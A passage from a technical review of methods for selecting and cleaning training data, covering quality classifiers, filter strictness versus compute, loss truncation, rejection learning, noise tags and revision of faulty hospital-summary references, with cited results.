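- Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, chose 5% to 15% of two Alpaca datasets by how quickly and consistently a small model learned each example. Their sets matched or beat both random and IFD-based selection in 19 of 24 comparisons judged by a language model.
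- *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) tested algorithms that look for examples resembling a target task. The method that worked best with small sets lost much of its advantage as the sets grew towards 10,000 examples. With a different pool of candidates, no algorithm showed a consistent pattern.
- *Rethinking Data Selection as Distribution Matching on Semantic Manifolds* (2026), from November, calls random selection a very strong baseline that many methods fail to beat. Its own method beat random selection across three datasets, six models and three set sizes, and beat the full data in half of the combinations of model and size.

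Random samples do well partly because they cover the whole range of requests, while many of the top-ranked examples can be similar. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) tried filling half of the training set with the highest-scoring examples and the other half at random. This mix beat using only the highest-scoring examples in three of five instruction-tuning set-ups.

A random sample also has the same share of errors as the full dataset. If it works as well as a selected set, either the score failed to find the errors or the errors did little harm. Both are plausible when a strong model wrote the answers. A dataset with errors as damaging as reversed answers would still need filtering.

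How well an answer fits the model may matter more than its general quality. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) collected several answers to each of about 80,800 reasoning and coding problems, removed the incorrect ones, and kept those to which the model to be trained already assigned the highest probability. Llama-3.1-8B then averaged 41.5% on coding and mathematics tests, compared with 36.8% when trained on the original answers and 38.8% when trained on answers by the much larger Llama-3.1-405B. Training on three times as many randomly chosen answers gave 31.7%. Since all the new answers had passed a correctness check, removing errors can't account for much of the gain. The gain is more consistent with the finding that references beyond a model's knowledge can harm it even when they are true.

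### The quality classifier as a likelihood ratio

Web collections contain billions of pages, too many for a large language model to grade. Developers instead train a small model, called a quality classifier, to distinguish a chosen set of good documents, such as encyclopedia articles or well-written answers, from an equal number of documents from an ordinary web crawl. They then keep the pages that the classifier rates most likely to belong to the good set.

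Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a study from Apple, show what an ideal classifier of this kind computes. If p_good(x) is the probability of document x in the good set and p_web(x) its probability in the crawl, the score is

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

The score rises with the ratio p_good(x) / p_web(x), so ranking pages by either gives the same order. The table gives invented probabilities, in millionths, for three kinds of page.

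| Page | In the good set | In the crawl | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday advice | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Worked science answer | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.91 |
| List of products for sale | 0.01 | 5 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Everyday advice is four times as common in the good set as worked science answers, but the classifier ranks it far lower because it is also very common on the web. A strict threshold would remove all the advice, so the filtered data would lack the most common kind of good document and resemble the good set less than one might expect.

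Nait Saada and colleagues found this effect when they trained models of 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections from RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens, using five good sets. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, although the selection eventually became too narrow when the good set was mathematical web pages. But as the filter became stricter, the models' log loss on the good set first fell and then rose, except when ARC-Easy itself was the good set. With two of the good sets, a strict enough filter gave a higher loss than no filter.

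To find the cause, the team divided one good set into tenths by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the models kept improving on the top tenth but got much worse on the bottom tenth, whose documents looked most like ordinary web text. The classifier had in effect filtered the good set too, and the parts it scored highest were also the closest to the benchmark. This explains how test scores could rise while the fit to the good set got worse.

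A comparison with importance sampling, which picks web pages so that their overall distribution matches that of the good set, supports this account. When the good set was OpenOrca, a collection of machine-written answers, importance sampling gave a lower loss on it than the classifier did, but also lower benchmark accuracy.

The study concludes that the classifier helps mainly by removing bad pages, not by finding pages like the good ones. It also argues that filtered data can be better than the good data itself, but the evidence for this is less convincing. The team used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the crawl and treated the result as a new, practically unlimited good set. They then trained a second classifier on it and selected the top 1%. A model trained on the 20% reached 50.1% accuracy, and one trained on the 1% reached 53.8%. But the "good" data here was itself filtered web text,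 and stricter filtering had already improved the same kind of score. The result is therefore weak evidence that filtered data would be better than a large collection that people had written or checked with care.

### When style passes for quality

A classifier can use any feature that separates the good set from the crawl, even one unrelated to quality. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier trained on it scored short pages higher. This bias disappeared only when the team also used short web pages as the ordinary examples.

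If a score measures something like quality, training on high-scoring text should improve a model even on low-scoring text, because clean text is easier to learn from. The researchers who proposed this test found that the prediction largely held when they made bad documents by shuffling words, but not when they used classifier scores. Training on pages with middling scores worked better than training on high-scoring pages, both for the lowest-scoring 30% and for the top 5%, possibly because the middling pages were more varied.

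Writing style also affects scores. Many recent classifiers are trained on grades from a language model instead of a fixed set of good examples. The one used to filter FineWeb-Edu, a popular web dataset, predicts grades from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a common threshold is 3. In a May 2026 study, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change the presentation but not the information. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on FineWeb-Edu's classifier and from about 1.2 to 1.6 on two Nvidia classifiers. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas.

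These averages are still far below the threshold, but 5% to 7% of the rewritten pages passed after failing in their original form. (For FineWeb-Edu, the abstract gives about 7% and the main text 6%.) Someone could exploit this to slip text into training data by writing it in the style of an encyclopedia.

Some of the increase may be justified. A clearer page can be better training text even if it contains the same facts, which is part of the reason developers rewrite discarded web pages. But the language model's scores also seem too high. Students who applied the same criteria to 100 documents gave scores 0.77 points lower on average. The sample overstates the problem to some extent, since Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz drew it from pages whose scores had changed the most.

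Despite these faults, filtering of this kind clearly beats random selection when both provide the same amount of text. Busa-Fekete and colleagues, at Google, have a language model grade a small sample from each group of similar pages. Their program keeps the group if nearly all the sampled pages are good, discards it if nearly all are bad, and otherwise splits it and samples again. Models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters trained on 172 billion tokens chosen this way did significantly better on eight benchmarks than models trained on as many random tokens. The random tokens came from collections such as FineWeb that had already gone through basic cleaning. The new filter also did better than FineWeb-Edu's, but the two used different language models to grade pages, so the comparison does not show which method is better.

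Random selection does much worse relative to filtering on web text than on instruction data, probably because a web crawl contains far more worthless material.

### How strict a filter should be

A stricter filter leaves less text, which may be too little to train a large model. The best threshold therefore depends on how much computing the developers have for training, usually measured in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

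*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tests a filter that ranks web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions. Averaged over ten benchmarks, training on the filtered data took 4.7 times less compute to reach the same accuracy as training on unfiltered data. The reduction was about tenfold on ARC-Easy but less than twofold on Winogrande, a test of everyday language understanding. But models whose data targeted these benchmarks did worse on other tests than models trained with standard filters.

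With small budgets, keeping the top 3% of the text worked best, and with larger ones a looser filter did. The paper fits a formula to the trend, where C is the number of FLOPs:

best percentage to keep = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

This gives 4% for 10²⁰ FLOPs and 22% for 10²³, and would reach 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵. The last figure is only an extrapolation, since most of the training runs used at most 10²² FLOPs and, according to the paper, it is doubtful that the formula holds near 100%.

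Nait Saada and colleagues looked for the same trend with ordinary quality classifiers and found no clear one. They suspect that the earlier result depends on extrapolation. However, their own experiments may have been too small to show whether the trend exists. The largest training run they list, with 1.3 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, takes just under 10²¹ FLOPs by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. In the earlier study, the strictest filter was still the best with that much compute.

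Both studies assume that there is always enough fresh text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) examines what happens when fresh text is limited. The researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and applied five filters, the strictest of which left 2.1%. They then trained models of different sizes on each version for as long as further training helped, repeating the data when it ran out.

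Models of 330 million parameters or more eventually reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions. A model of 15 million parameters never did, apparently because it lacked the larger models' capacity to learn the good and bad text separately. The loss was measured on cleaner text than the raw crawl, so the unfiltered models did not benefit from a test set that matched their training data.

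Even web pages with their words in random order helped. When Mohri and colleagues added such pages to the original sample, a model of 330 million parameters ended up better than with the sample alone, unless the shuffled pages outnumbered the rest by eight to one. They expect that even this mixture would have helped with longer training. Shuffled text still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris" on a page about France. The only lasting harm was at the very start of a document, where there is too little text to tell whether the words will be in order.

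At current computing budgets, developers who can train on only part of the web still have good reason to choose the better part, because the computing needed for unfiltered text to win grows quickly with the amount of text. With a one-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text won after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. For a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that it would win only near 10³⁰ FLOPs, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. That projection extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a crawl 24,000 times as large as the largest of them.

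Whether filters can be dropped also depends on what is wrong with the text. A large model can recognise gibberish and shuffled words, but not a false statement in good prose. If the training data repeats often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen, Mohri and colleagues expect the model to learn it. They searched the crawl for pages about exam questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge them. Pages that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. The check was small and covered exam topics with rare keywords, so the ratio could be very different for popular myths. A quality classifier would do little to remove those myths, because it would score a well-written myth much like a well-written fact.

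## Discounting suspect references during training

Filtering out a faulty example also discards whatever is useful in it. *CaPE* (Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) trained BART, a pretrained text-generation model, on only the cleanest quarter of XSum. The model's summaries then contained 42.6% of the entities in the references, compared with 53.7% after training on the full dataset. Some of that drop is welcome, since many entities in XSum references are not in the article. But ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap with the reference, also fell, from 45.7 to 41.7.

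Several methods instead start from the whole dataset and reduce the influence of its doubtful parts. The simplest, loss truncation, skips the examples with the highest loss. It takes little computation and often reduces invented facts, but it relies on bad references having a higher loss than good ones. In some datasets the difference is tiny, and references with recurring errors can have a lower loss than good ones.

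### Loss truncation

Kang and Hashimoto's method has three steps:

1. Train the model on all the data with the ordinary log loss.
2. Record the losses of the last 10,000 examples and find the value that separates the highest share c from the rest (the 1 − c quantile).
3. Continue training, but skip every example whose loss is above that value, and update the value regularly.

The ordinary training comes first because a new model has high losses on all references, so the losses are a poor guide to reference quality. This training also lets the model learn grammar and style from references whose facts are wrong.

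Suppose that c = 0.2 and that 80% of recent losses are below 30. A batch of ten headlines has these (invented) losses:

12, 15, 17, 18, 19, 21, 22, 24, 33, 41

The program sets the last two losses to zero, and the model learns from the other eight. The two skipped headlines made up a third of the batch's total loss (74 out of 222). The program might skip no headlines in another batch, or five, because the threshold comes from the last 10,000 examples, not the batch itself.

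The program filters examples by loss alone, so the model misses a good example if the headline with a loss of 33 is accurate but oddly worded. The model still learns from the headline with a loss of 19, even if it contains a plausible invented date.

### What the bound promises

Kang and Hashimoto justify the method with a bound on the total variation distance (TV) between the model's outputs and the references, which runs from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1:

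TV(p̂, p_ref)² ≤ ½ KL(p_t ‖ p̂) + 2c + c²

Here p_t is the distribution of the references that remain after removing a share c. If the model fits these references well, there is a limit to how easily its outputs can be distinguished from the full set of references. Ignoring the removed references raises that limit by the terms 2c + c².

Without truncation, the corresponding bound is half the KL divergence from the full data. For a model that fits 80% of the references perfectly and never produces the other 20%, this bound is infinite. The truncated bound limits the distance to √0.44, or about 0.66, when the true distance is 0.2.

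The bound is loose. The distance can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once c is above about 0.41, and Kang and Hashimoto used c = 0.6 for Gigaword headlines. An earlier step in their proof gives a tighter limit, √(½ KL) + c, which can still be informative at c = 0.6 and equals exactly 0.2 in the example.

Both versions hold whether the program removes good references or bad ones, and they measure closeness to the full set of references, including the faulty ones, so neither guarantees accuracy. The only reason to expect more accurate headlines is the observation that faulty headlines tend to have high losses.

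### Accuracy ratings on Gigaword

To test this, Kang and Hashimoto took 312 examples and asked two crowd workers per example to rate how much of the headline's information was in the article. Higher ratings are better, and the standard errors are 0.05 or 0.06.

| Headlines | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Loss truncation with rejection sampling | 3.79 |
| Human references | 3.63 |
| Log loss, beam search | 3.51 |
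| Log loss, sampling from the likeliest words only | 3.29 and 3.42 |
| Log loss, ordinary sampling | 2.96 |

The model could beat the human references because about a third of them add facts. However, the winning system combined loss truncation with rejection sampling, which generates many headlines and picks one at random from the 10% with the lowest loss. Kang and Hashimoto did not collect accuracy ratings for loss truncation alone or for rejection sampling with an ordinary model, so the ratings do not show how much of the gain came from truncation.

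The general quality and diversity of the headlines were measured separately. Compared with ordinary sampling, truncation alone raised the quality score from 0.58 to 0.70 and lowered the diversity score from 0.98 to 0.88. Adding rejection sampling raised quality to 0.92 but reduced diversity to 0.12, lower than with beam search (0.18).

The method also discarded good headlines. By the paper's definition, c = 0.6 means skipping 60% of the data, but only 35% of the headlines needed facts missing from the source. Even a perfect ranking would have skipped more than a third of the supported headlines.

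### Skipping single words

Most of a faulty summary is usually correct. One XSum reference reports that the rugby player Jack Lam has signed a new contract, but it includes his first name, his club's division and the contract's end date, which are not in the article. In *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) skip high-loss tokens instead of whole summaries. In this example, training skipped "Jack", "Championship" and "2018" but kept the rest of the player's name.

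On XSum, skipping the half of the tokens with the highest loss during training made the model's summaries more factual, but skipping whole reference summaries with high average loss did not. Goyal and colleagues suggest that three or four wrong words in a 20-word summary raise its average loss too little to make it stand out. Their method still misses unsupported tokens that are easy to predict from the previous token. For example, it skipped "two" in the unsupported "two-year" but kept "year".

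Masking can also rely on a trained detector instead of the loss. The one in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) checks each pair of grammatically linked words against the article. Training then uses

loss = −Σ mᵢ log p̂(yᵢ | x, earlier words)

where mᵢ is 1 if the detector finds word i supported and 0 if not. The model still sees a masked word as context for the next one, but receives no training to produce it. With 50,000 XSum examples, this lowered the share of output sentences with a detected error from 74.0% to 61.4%, compared with 70.9% for loss truncation. The same detector did the masking and the scoring, which probably flatters the result.

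The main drawback is the detector, which needed 2,000 summaries in which people had marked the errors. Only 62% of the words it flagged were unsupported, so masking also removed many supported words. Detectors trained on XSum also transferred poorly to CNN/DM, reaching at most 55.9% accuracy where guessing would give 50%.

### Letting the model reject a word

Skipping a suspect word during training does not teach the model what to write instead. One BBC article describes a planned cancer research centre without giving its cost. An ordinary BART model's six best summaries each gave a different sum, from £1.2m to £5m, and the reference gave another, £12.8m.

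Cao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization*, add one option to the model's vocabulary, which means "reject". If r is the probability of rejecting and q is the reference token's probability among the ordinary tokens, the loss for that token is

(1 − r) × (−log q) − α log(1 − r)

The first term shrinks as the model rejects more, and the second penalises rejection. With α = 1, raising r from 0 to 0.8 lowers the loss from 4.6 to 2.5 for a token the model predicts poorly (q = 0.01), but raises it from 0.1 to 1.6 for an easy token (q = 0.9). Rejection can lower the loss only when q is below e^(−α), or about 37% for α = 1. The method starts with ordinary training, as loss truncation does, and applies the new loss only to entities.

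During beam search, the trained model uses r to penalise candidate summaries, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. It never outputs the reject option itself. In the research centre example, it selected a summary stating only that details of the centre had been revealed.

Cao and colleagues compared the method with both kinds of truncation on XSum. An automatic detector judged whether the article supported each summary.

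| Training | Supported summaries | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 34.6% | 45.1 |
| Skip 50% of summaries | 37.5% | 43.7 |
| Skip 50% of tokens | 36.6% | 42.2 |
| Skip 70% of tokens | 41.7% | 35.5 |
| Rejection learning, no penalty | 39.1% | 45.1 |
| Rejection learning, λ = 5 | 43.4% | 41.4 |

Here skipping summaries worked slightly better than skipping the same share of tokens, contrary to what Goyal and colleagues found. Neither helped much at 50%. Rejection learning helped more, without lowering ROUGE. ROUGE fell with λ = 5, perhaps partly because the model invented fewer details that happen to match the reference.

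Rejection learning also rejects some correct entities. In human-annotated summaries, the model rejected 77.6% of the false entities, but also 13.0% of the supported ones and 25.4% of those that were true but not in the article. Raising α to 2 reduced wrong rejections, but also lowered the share of false entities caught to 68.7%. The penalty also depends on having alternatives to choose from, so with a beam width of 1 the system made about as many errors as ordinary BART.

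### Labelling the noise

*Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) keeps every training example but labels each one by how noisy it appears. It uses WikiBio, which pairs tables of facts with opening sentences from Wikipedia biographies; 62% of these references contain information that is not in the table. A program scores each reference for noise, divides the scores into five levels and adds a tag for the level to the source. The model learns which kind of text goes with each tag, and when it writes a new biography, it is always given the tag for the least noise.

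Filippova tried two scores. One is the share of the reference's words that are missing from the table, which works only when the source and reference use similar vocabulary. The other compares a model that takes the table as input with one trained only on the references. If a reference calls someone "a French writer" but the table gives no nationality, the model with the table favours the profession after "a", which makes "French" less probable than it is under the other model. The score is the share of tokens that the model with the table predicts wrongly and gives a lower probability than the other model does. Unlike a raw loss, it does not penalise a word merely for being rare, because a rare word is unlikely under both models.

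Tagging reduced coverage only slightly, if at all. With tags based on the second score, which requires training another model, the biographies conveyed 4.5 table entries on average, as many as those of a model trained without tags. With tags based on word overlap, they conveyed 4.3. The noisier examples were still useful for training, since using only the cleanest fifth of the data by word overlap gave a recall of 37.7, against 40.9 for tagging all of it, on a measure that takes the table into account.

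### Subtracting a noisy model

CaPE, the method of Choubey and colleagues, applies the same idea to the model's weights. They train a base model on everything, then fine-tune one copy on the cleanest examples and another on the noisiest. The final weights are

θ = θ_base + α(θ_clean − θ_noisy)

If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the clean copy and 0.48 in the noisy one, α = 0.4 changes it to 0.50 + 0.4 × (0.53 − 0.48) = 0.52. The two copies should differ mainly in how often they invent facts, so adding a fraction of the difference should move the base model away from inventing them.

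Choubey and colleagues choose the examples using entity matching or a detector of unsupported word pairs. The best-balanced version raised the share of XSum summaries with no detected error from 34.8% to 40.6%, with almost no change in ROUGE-1. With α = 1, the share rose to 48.8%, but ROUGE-1 fell by 1.8 points. The extra fine-tuning lengthens training by up to 14%, not counting the time to score the data, and doesn't slow generation.

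These gains may be overstated, because the detector that measured them also helped choose the training examples. On a separate entailment test, the XSum score rose only from 22.7 to 23.1. Human judgments are better evidence for all of these methods.

| Method | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Masking with a detector | 50 XSum articles | Rated factual 46.5% of the time, against 37.4% for ordinary training |
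| Rejection learning (λ = 2) | 150 XSum articles | Preferred for 39.3%, ordinary training for 23.3% |
| Control codes | 200 WikiBio tables | 76% (word overlap) or 66% (two models) faithful, against 51% untagged |
| CaPE | 100 XSum articles | More factual than the base model for 19, less for 14 |

The difference for CaPE and rejection learning's narrower lead over token truncation (32.0% to 26.0%) could both easily be due to chance. Control codes produced the largest gain, but Filippova tested them on a small network without pretraining, which had more room to improve.

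### When bad references do not have high losses

Both kinds of truncation and rejection learning treat a high loss as a sign of a bad reference. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* tests this on five summarisation and simplification datasets, counting a reference as bad if it names an entity that its source does not. Before fine-tuning, bad references did not have significantly higher losses on any of the datasets. After one pass through the data they did, but the losses of good and bad references overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them cleanly. On XSum, the average loss was 0.049 for bad references and 0.043 for good ones.

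Loss truncation generally helped more when the gap in loss between bad and good references was larger. On MedEasi, a set of simplified medical sentences, bad references had two and a half times the loss of good ones, and truncation cut the share of outputs with unsupported entities from 35.7% to 4.6%. On XSum, it cut the share only from 76.9% to 72.6%. Adams and colleagues also found loss truncation weak on hospital notes.

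Counting only the loss on entities separated good references from bad ones much better on four of the datasets. On Cochrane, a collection of medical reviews, it reduced the share of outputs with unsupported entities to 20.6%, compared with 42.7% for ordinary truncation, but overlap with the references also fell sharply. On XSum, however, unsupported entities had a lower average loss than supported ones (0.95 against 1.35). The model in this test had already been fine-tuned on XSum, so it may have learned some of the invented details.

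A correct reference can have a high loss simply because it is hard. Cao and colleagues give the example of a summary that requires arithmetic on figures in the article, and say they do not know how often their method would reject such cases. Developers still use loss filters. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which trains robots on recorded human actions, skips high-loss samples while warning that a large loss does not show that the action was wrong. Its threshold has a fixed minimum, so the hardest sample in an easy batch is not necessarily skipped.

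Recurring errors are a more serious problem, because their loss falls as the model learns them. Once a model matches its data, an output that makes up a share s of the references for a source has a loss of −ln s. Suppose again that 1% of translations are copies of the source and the rest are spread evenly over 1,000 valid versions. Each copy then has a loss of 4.6 and each valid translation a loss of 6.9, so loss truncation would skip valid translations before it skipped any copies.

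Starting truncation earlier would catch more of these errors, but losses are least informative early in training. There may be a useful interval after the losses become informative and before the model learns the errors. Goyal and colleagues begin skipping tokens halfway through training because they found that models learn XSum's supported words early and its invented ones later.

Some recurring errors also remain partly unpredictable. Many Cochrane references state how current the evidence is, with a date that the source does not give. An ordinary fine-tuned model learned to add this statement with wrong dates, but in the one example shown for each method, the model trained with loss truncation left it out. The date stays hard to predict even after a model learns the wording. If 60 months were equally likely, the date's loss would stay at about 4.1 however long the model trained.

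### Tests on large language models

Researchers have since tried loss-based methods on models with billions of parameters. In *MANTRA*, Zhao, Fard and Wu (2025) fine-tuned code models to describe programs after replacing 5%, 10% or 15% of the descriptions with random tokens. Their method groups examples by loss and drops those that persistently behave like noise. They report that it helped all five models they tested. Random tokens should be the easiest noise to detect, but of the three large models, only CodeLlama had clearly different losses for good and bad examples. The difference was less pronounced in StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder.

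Skipping unlikely tokens can help a large model even when the data has not been deliberately corrupted. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on worked mathematics solutions and ignored every token to which the model gave a probability below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests, compared with 22.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 20.2% before fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B reached 10.3% instead of 6.5%. They did not test whether the skipped tokens were wrong, so the gain may come from not training the model on text that does not fit what it has already learned.

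Another version replaces −log p with 1 − p, so no token can add more than 1 to the loss. It did about as well in mathematics, but it made almost no difference in medical reasoning, and ordinary log loss was better for puzzles of a kind absent from pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the models gave the reference tokens an average probability of about 0.8 in mathematics, 0.5 in medicine and 0.01 in the puzzles. When nearly every token has a low probability, as in the puzzles, low probability doesn't distinguish mistakes from material the model has yet to learn.

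*RobustFT* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) looks for wrong responses in fine-tuning data by comparing each reference with the model's direct answer and with its answer after step-by-step reasoning, rather than by using the loss. If the three disagree, the system writes a new answer, guided by similar trusted examples. It keeps only the half of these new answers in which the model is most confident.

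The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Without fine-tuning, the model scored 65.3%.

| Share of wrong responses | Ordinary fine-tuning | Model picks the good examples itself | RobustFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 59.5% | 59.1% | 68.2% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 53.4% | 68.0% |
| 70% | 37.3% | 44.0% | 67.6% |

RobustFT prevented nearly all the damage, but it beat the original model by only two to three points. Its result hardly depended on the amount of noise, which suggests that much of the useful information came from the model rather than the references. Like low-loss selection, the check also passes a wrong reference if it matches a mistake the model already makes.

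## Correcting faulty references instead of discarding them

RobustFT writes new answers to replace suspect ones, and several other methods also correct faulty references instead of removing them. Revision matters most when filtering would leave too little data. With hospital records, a model trained on revised references mentioned unsupported diagnoses, medicines and procedures about a fifth as often as one trained on filtered references. But most revisers are language models, which add errors of their own, and the automatic measures researchers use to choose revisions miss some of them.

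### Changing the source to fit the text

A developer can resolve a mismatch by changing either half of the pair, and the source is sometimes far easier to change. Dušek and colleagues did this with the E2E restaurant descriptions. They kept every description as the worker had written it, used their pattern-matching script to list the facts it stated, and made that list the new source. For the shortest description of the coffee shop Cotto, the new source left out the two facts that the worker had omitted. For the one that wrongly put Cotto in the city centre, the script changed the location in the source to match. The original source had Cotto by the riverside, but the change does no harm because the model only has to learn to express whatever facts it receives.

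A script can do this because deleting a fact from a list requires no writing, unlike adding one to a description. The team then trained TGen, a small neural generator, on the original and the corrected data. TGen can also use a reranker, which picks the candidate description that a classifier predicts will have the fewest slot errors. The table gives slot error rates on the original test set, including those for runs in which the team repaired only one kind of mismatch.

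| Training data | Without reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.94% | 4.27% |
| Only additions repaired | 13.09% | 3.09% |
| Only omissions repaired | 2.61% | 0.53% |
| Fully corrected | 0.97% | 0.12% |

Correcting the data reduced errors more than the reranker did. Nearly all of the improvement came from repairing omissions, here by deleting source facts that the description did not mention. When those facts stayed in the source, the model learned to skip some of its input. Skipped facts made up 15.77 of the 15.94 points of error. A hand check of 100 outputs per version, all with the reranker, found 22 missing facts with the original data, 23 with only additions repaired, one with only omissions repaired, and none with the fully corrected data.

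Additions may look harmless partly because the test sources contain more facts than the training ones (6.91 on average, against 5.52), and many contain all eight possible facts, which leaves nothing to add. Repairing omissions may also have made the training examples more complex, which Dušek and colleagues think could explain part of the gain.

The script made mistakes, such as failing to recognise "a price range of £20" in one description of Cotto and deleting the price from the source. In a hand-checked sample, 4.2% of slots in the corrected data were still wrong. TGen, trained on the corrected data, had a lower error rate, as one would expect if the script's mistakes were scattered. The corrected data reduced the error rate of another generator, SC-LSTM, only from 31.5% to 29.4%, but that model performed poorly on the dataset in any case.

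Adding missing details to the source works only if developers can edit it and users will later supply complete sources. For example, a developer could make one training pair consistent by adding the missing cough medicine to the patient's notes, but the next patient's notes would still lack such details.

### Teaching a model to revise hospital summaries

*Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* changes the references instead. Nobody had a large set of faulty hospital summaries with corrections alongside, so Adams and colleagues made training examples by damaging good sentences. Their method has five steps:

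1. Match each reference sentence with the few source sentences that best cover its content.
2. Sort the reference sentences. About 417,000 passed the test for support and stayed as they were; the other 595,000 needed revision.
3. Corrupt the supported sentences, to get realistic faulty versions whose correct form is known.
4. Train a reviser to turn a faulty sentence and its matching source sentences into a supported one.
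5. Have the reviser write ten candidates for each unsupported sentence, and put the best one into the training set.

The team trained a BART model to write the false sentences, because just swapping one medicine for another would give clumsy, easily recognised fakes. The model first learned to restore sentences after the team had deleted a stretch of words and exchanged some medical entities for related ones. To get false sentences from it, they then hid the original entities and gave it a code specifying one more exchange than it needed to restore the sentence, and the model filled the gaps with plausible inventions. About 38% of the entities in its output were unsupported, close to the 40% in the real references. The figure was only 21% for a version trained without the exchanges.

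The reviser learned from good and bad revisions. In a good revision, it restores the original sentence from a corrupted one. Sometimes the faulty input was an unrelated sentence from the same patient's summary, which taught the reviser to ignore the input and summarise the source when nothing was worth keeping. A bad revision replaces one corruption with another, or leaves a sentence unchanged when the source does not support it. The training objective rewards the good and penalises the bad:

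loss = −log p(good revision) − log(1 − p(bad revision))

The first term is the ordinary log loss. The second is close to zero when the reviser assigns the bad revision a low probability, and grows without limit as that probability approaches 1.

Some sentences need only two words removed, such as "without complications", while others need a complete rewrite. The reviser tended to change good sentences too much and bad ones too little. Adams and colleagues therefore labelled each training example with the share of its words copied from the faulty sentence and the share copied from the source. When revising real references, they varied the share to be copied from the source to produce the ten candidates. They kept the candidate with the highest BERTScore precision against the source. In a second version, they also penalised copying long passages and kept the candidate that scored best after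 the penalty.

### Revision compared with the other remedies

The team trained Longformer, a summariser that accepts long inputs, on each version of the data. Coverage in the table is the share of the reference's supported entities that the summary mentions.

| Training references | Hallucinated entities | Entailed sentences | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 48.4% | 48.2% |
| Original, tagged by noise level | 36.5% | 51.5% | 49.0% |
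| Loss truncation | 36.3% | 51.7% | 47.4% |
| Unsupported entities masked in training | 33.8% | 55.0% | 47.7% |
| Filtered: admission note available | 20.1% | 61.6% | 41.2% |
| Filtered: most content supported | 18.4% | 61.6% | 46.9% |
| Unsupported sentences replaced by source sentences | 5.4% | 78.6% | 52.4% |
| Revised, closest to source | 3.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Revised, less copying | 5.6% | 76.3% | 57.1% |

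Filtering halved the hallucinations, but it left only about 6,000 of 45,000 examples and slightly reduced coverage. The methods that discount suspect references hardly helped. Adams and colleagues suggest that a model learns to invent facts during the ordinary training that precedes loss truncation and does not unlearn this afterwards. Results were similar with BART as the summariser, where 38.9% of entities were hallucinated with the original references, 40.9% with loss truncation, 22.9% with the better filter and 7.3% with revision.

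Replacing each unsupported sentence with the most similar source sentence achieved most of the reduction without a trained reviser, bringing hallucinations down to 5.4%. The resulting summaries were worse in style, with note headings and long lists of readings. Surprisingly, the model trained on these references hallucinated slightly more than the one trained on the closest revisions, even though references copied from the source contain no unsupported entities.

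The team also removed parts of the method one at a time, using the version with less copying. The share of entailed sentences fell from 76.3% to 72.1% without the corrupted sentences, to 73.8% without the unrelated ones and to 72.4% without the bad revisions. Without control over copying, the reviser could write only one candidate for each sentence, and the share fell to 62.5%, barely above the 61.6% for filtering. Most of the advantage over filtering therefore came from writing several candidates and choosing among them.

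The reviser can also correct finished summaries. When it corrected those from the model trained on the original references, the corrected sentences were more faithful than uncorrected ones with the same amount of copying. Starting summariser training from the reviser's weights instead of BART's lowered hallucinations, from 25.6% to 23.0% on one filtered dataset.

### What the scores leave out

Adams and colleagues chose revisions by their similarity to the source, so the revisions were likely to score well on that measure. They also decided which sentences were supported using the same entity matching that determines the hallucination rate, so that rate is not independent either. The rise in the entailment score from 48.4% to 83.7% is better evidence because the score comes from a separate model, but it can also be higher for text that stays close to the notes.

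Such measures can miss errors, as the paper's opening example shows. The reviser replaced the sentence about Robitussin and codeine with "When she arrived on the floor, she was on BiPAP and had a cough." BiPAP is a form of breathing support. The paper calls this revision supported, and both of its entities occur in the notes. But according to the notes, the emergency ward put the patient on BiPAP and then transferred her "off of it", and she spent the night on ordinary oxygen. The reviser therefore appears to have replaced a sentence that was probably true with a false one.

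An experienced clinician also rated summaries of ten patients from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written which.

| Training references | Consistent with notes | Relevance | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Filtered: most content supported | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Revised, less copying | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 |

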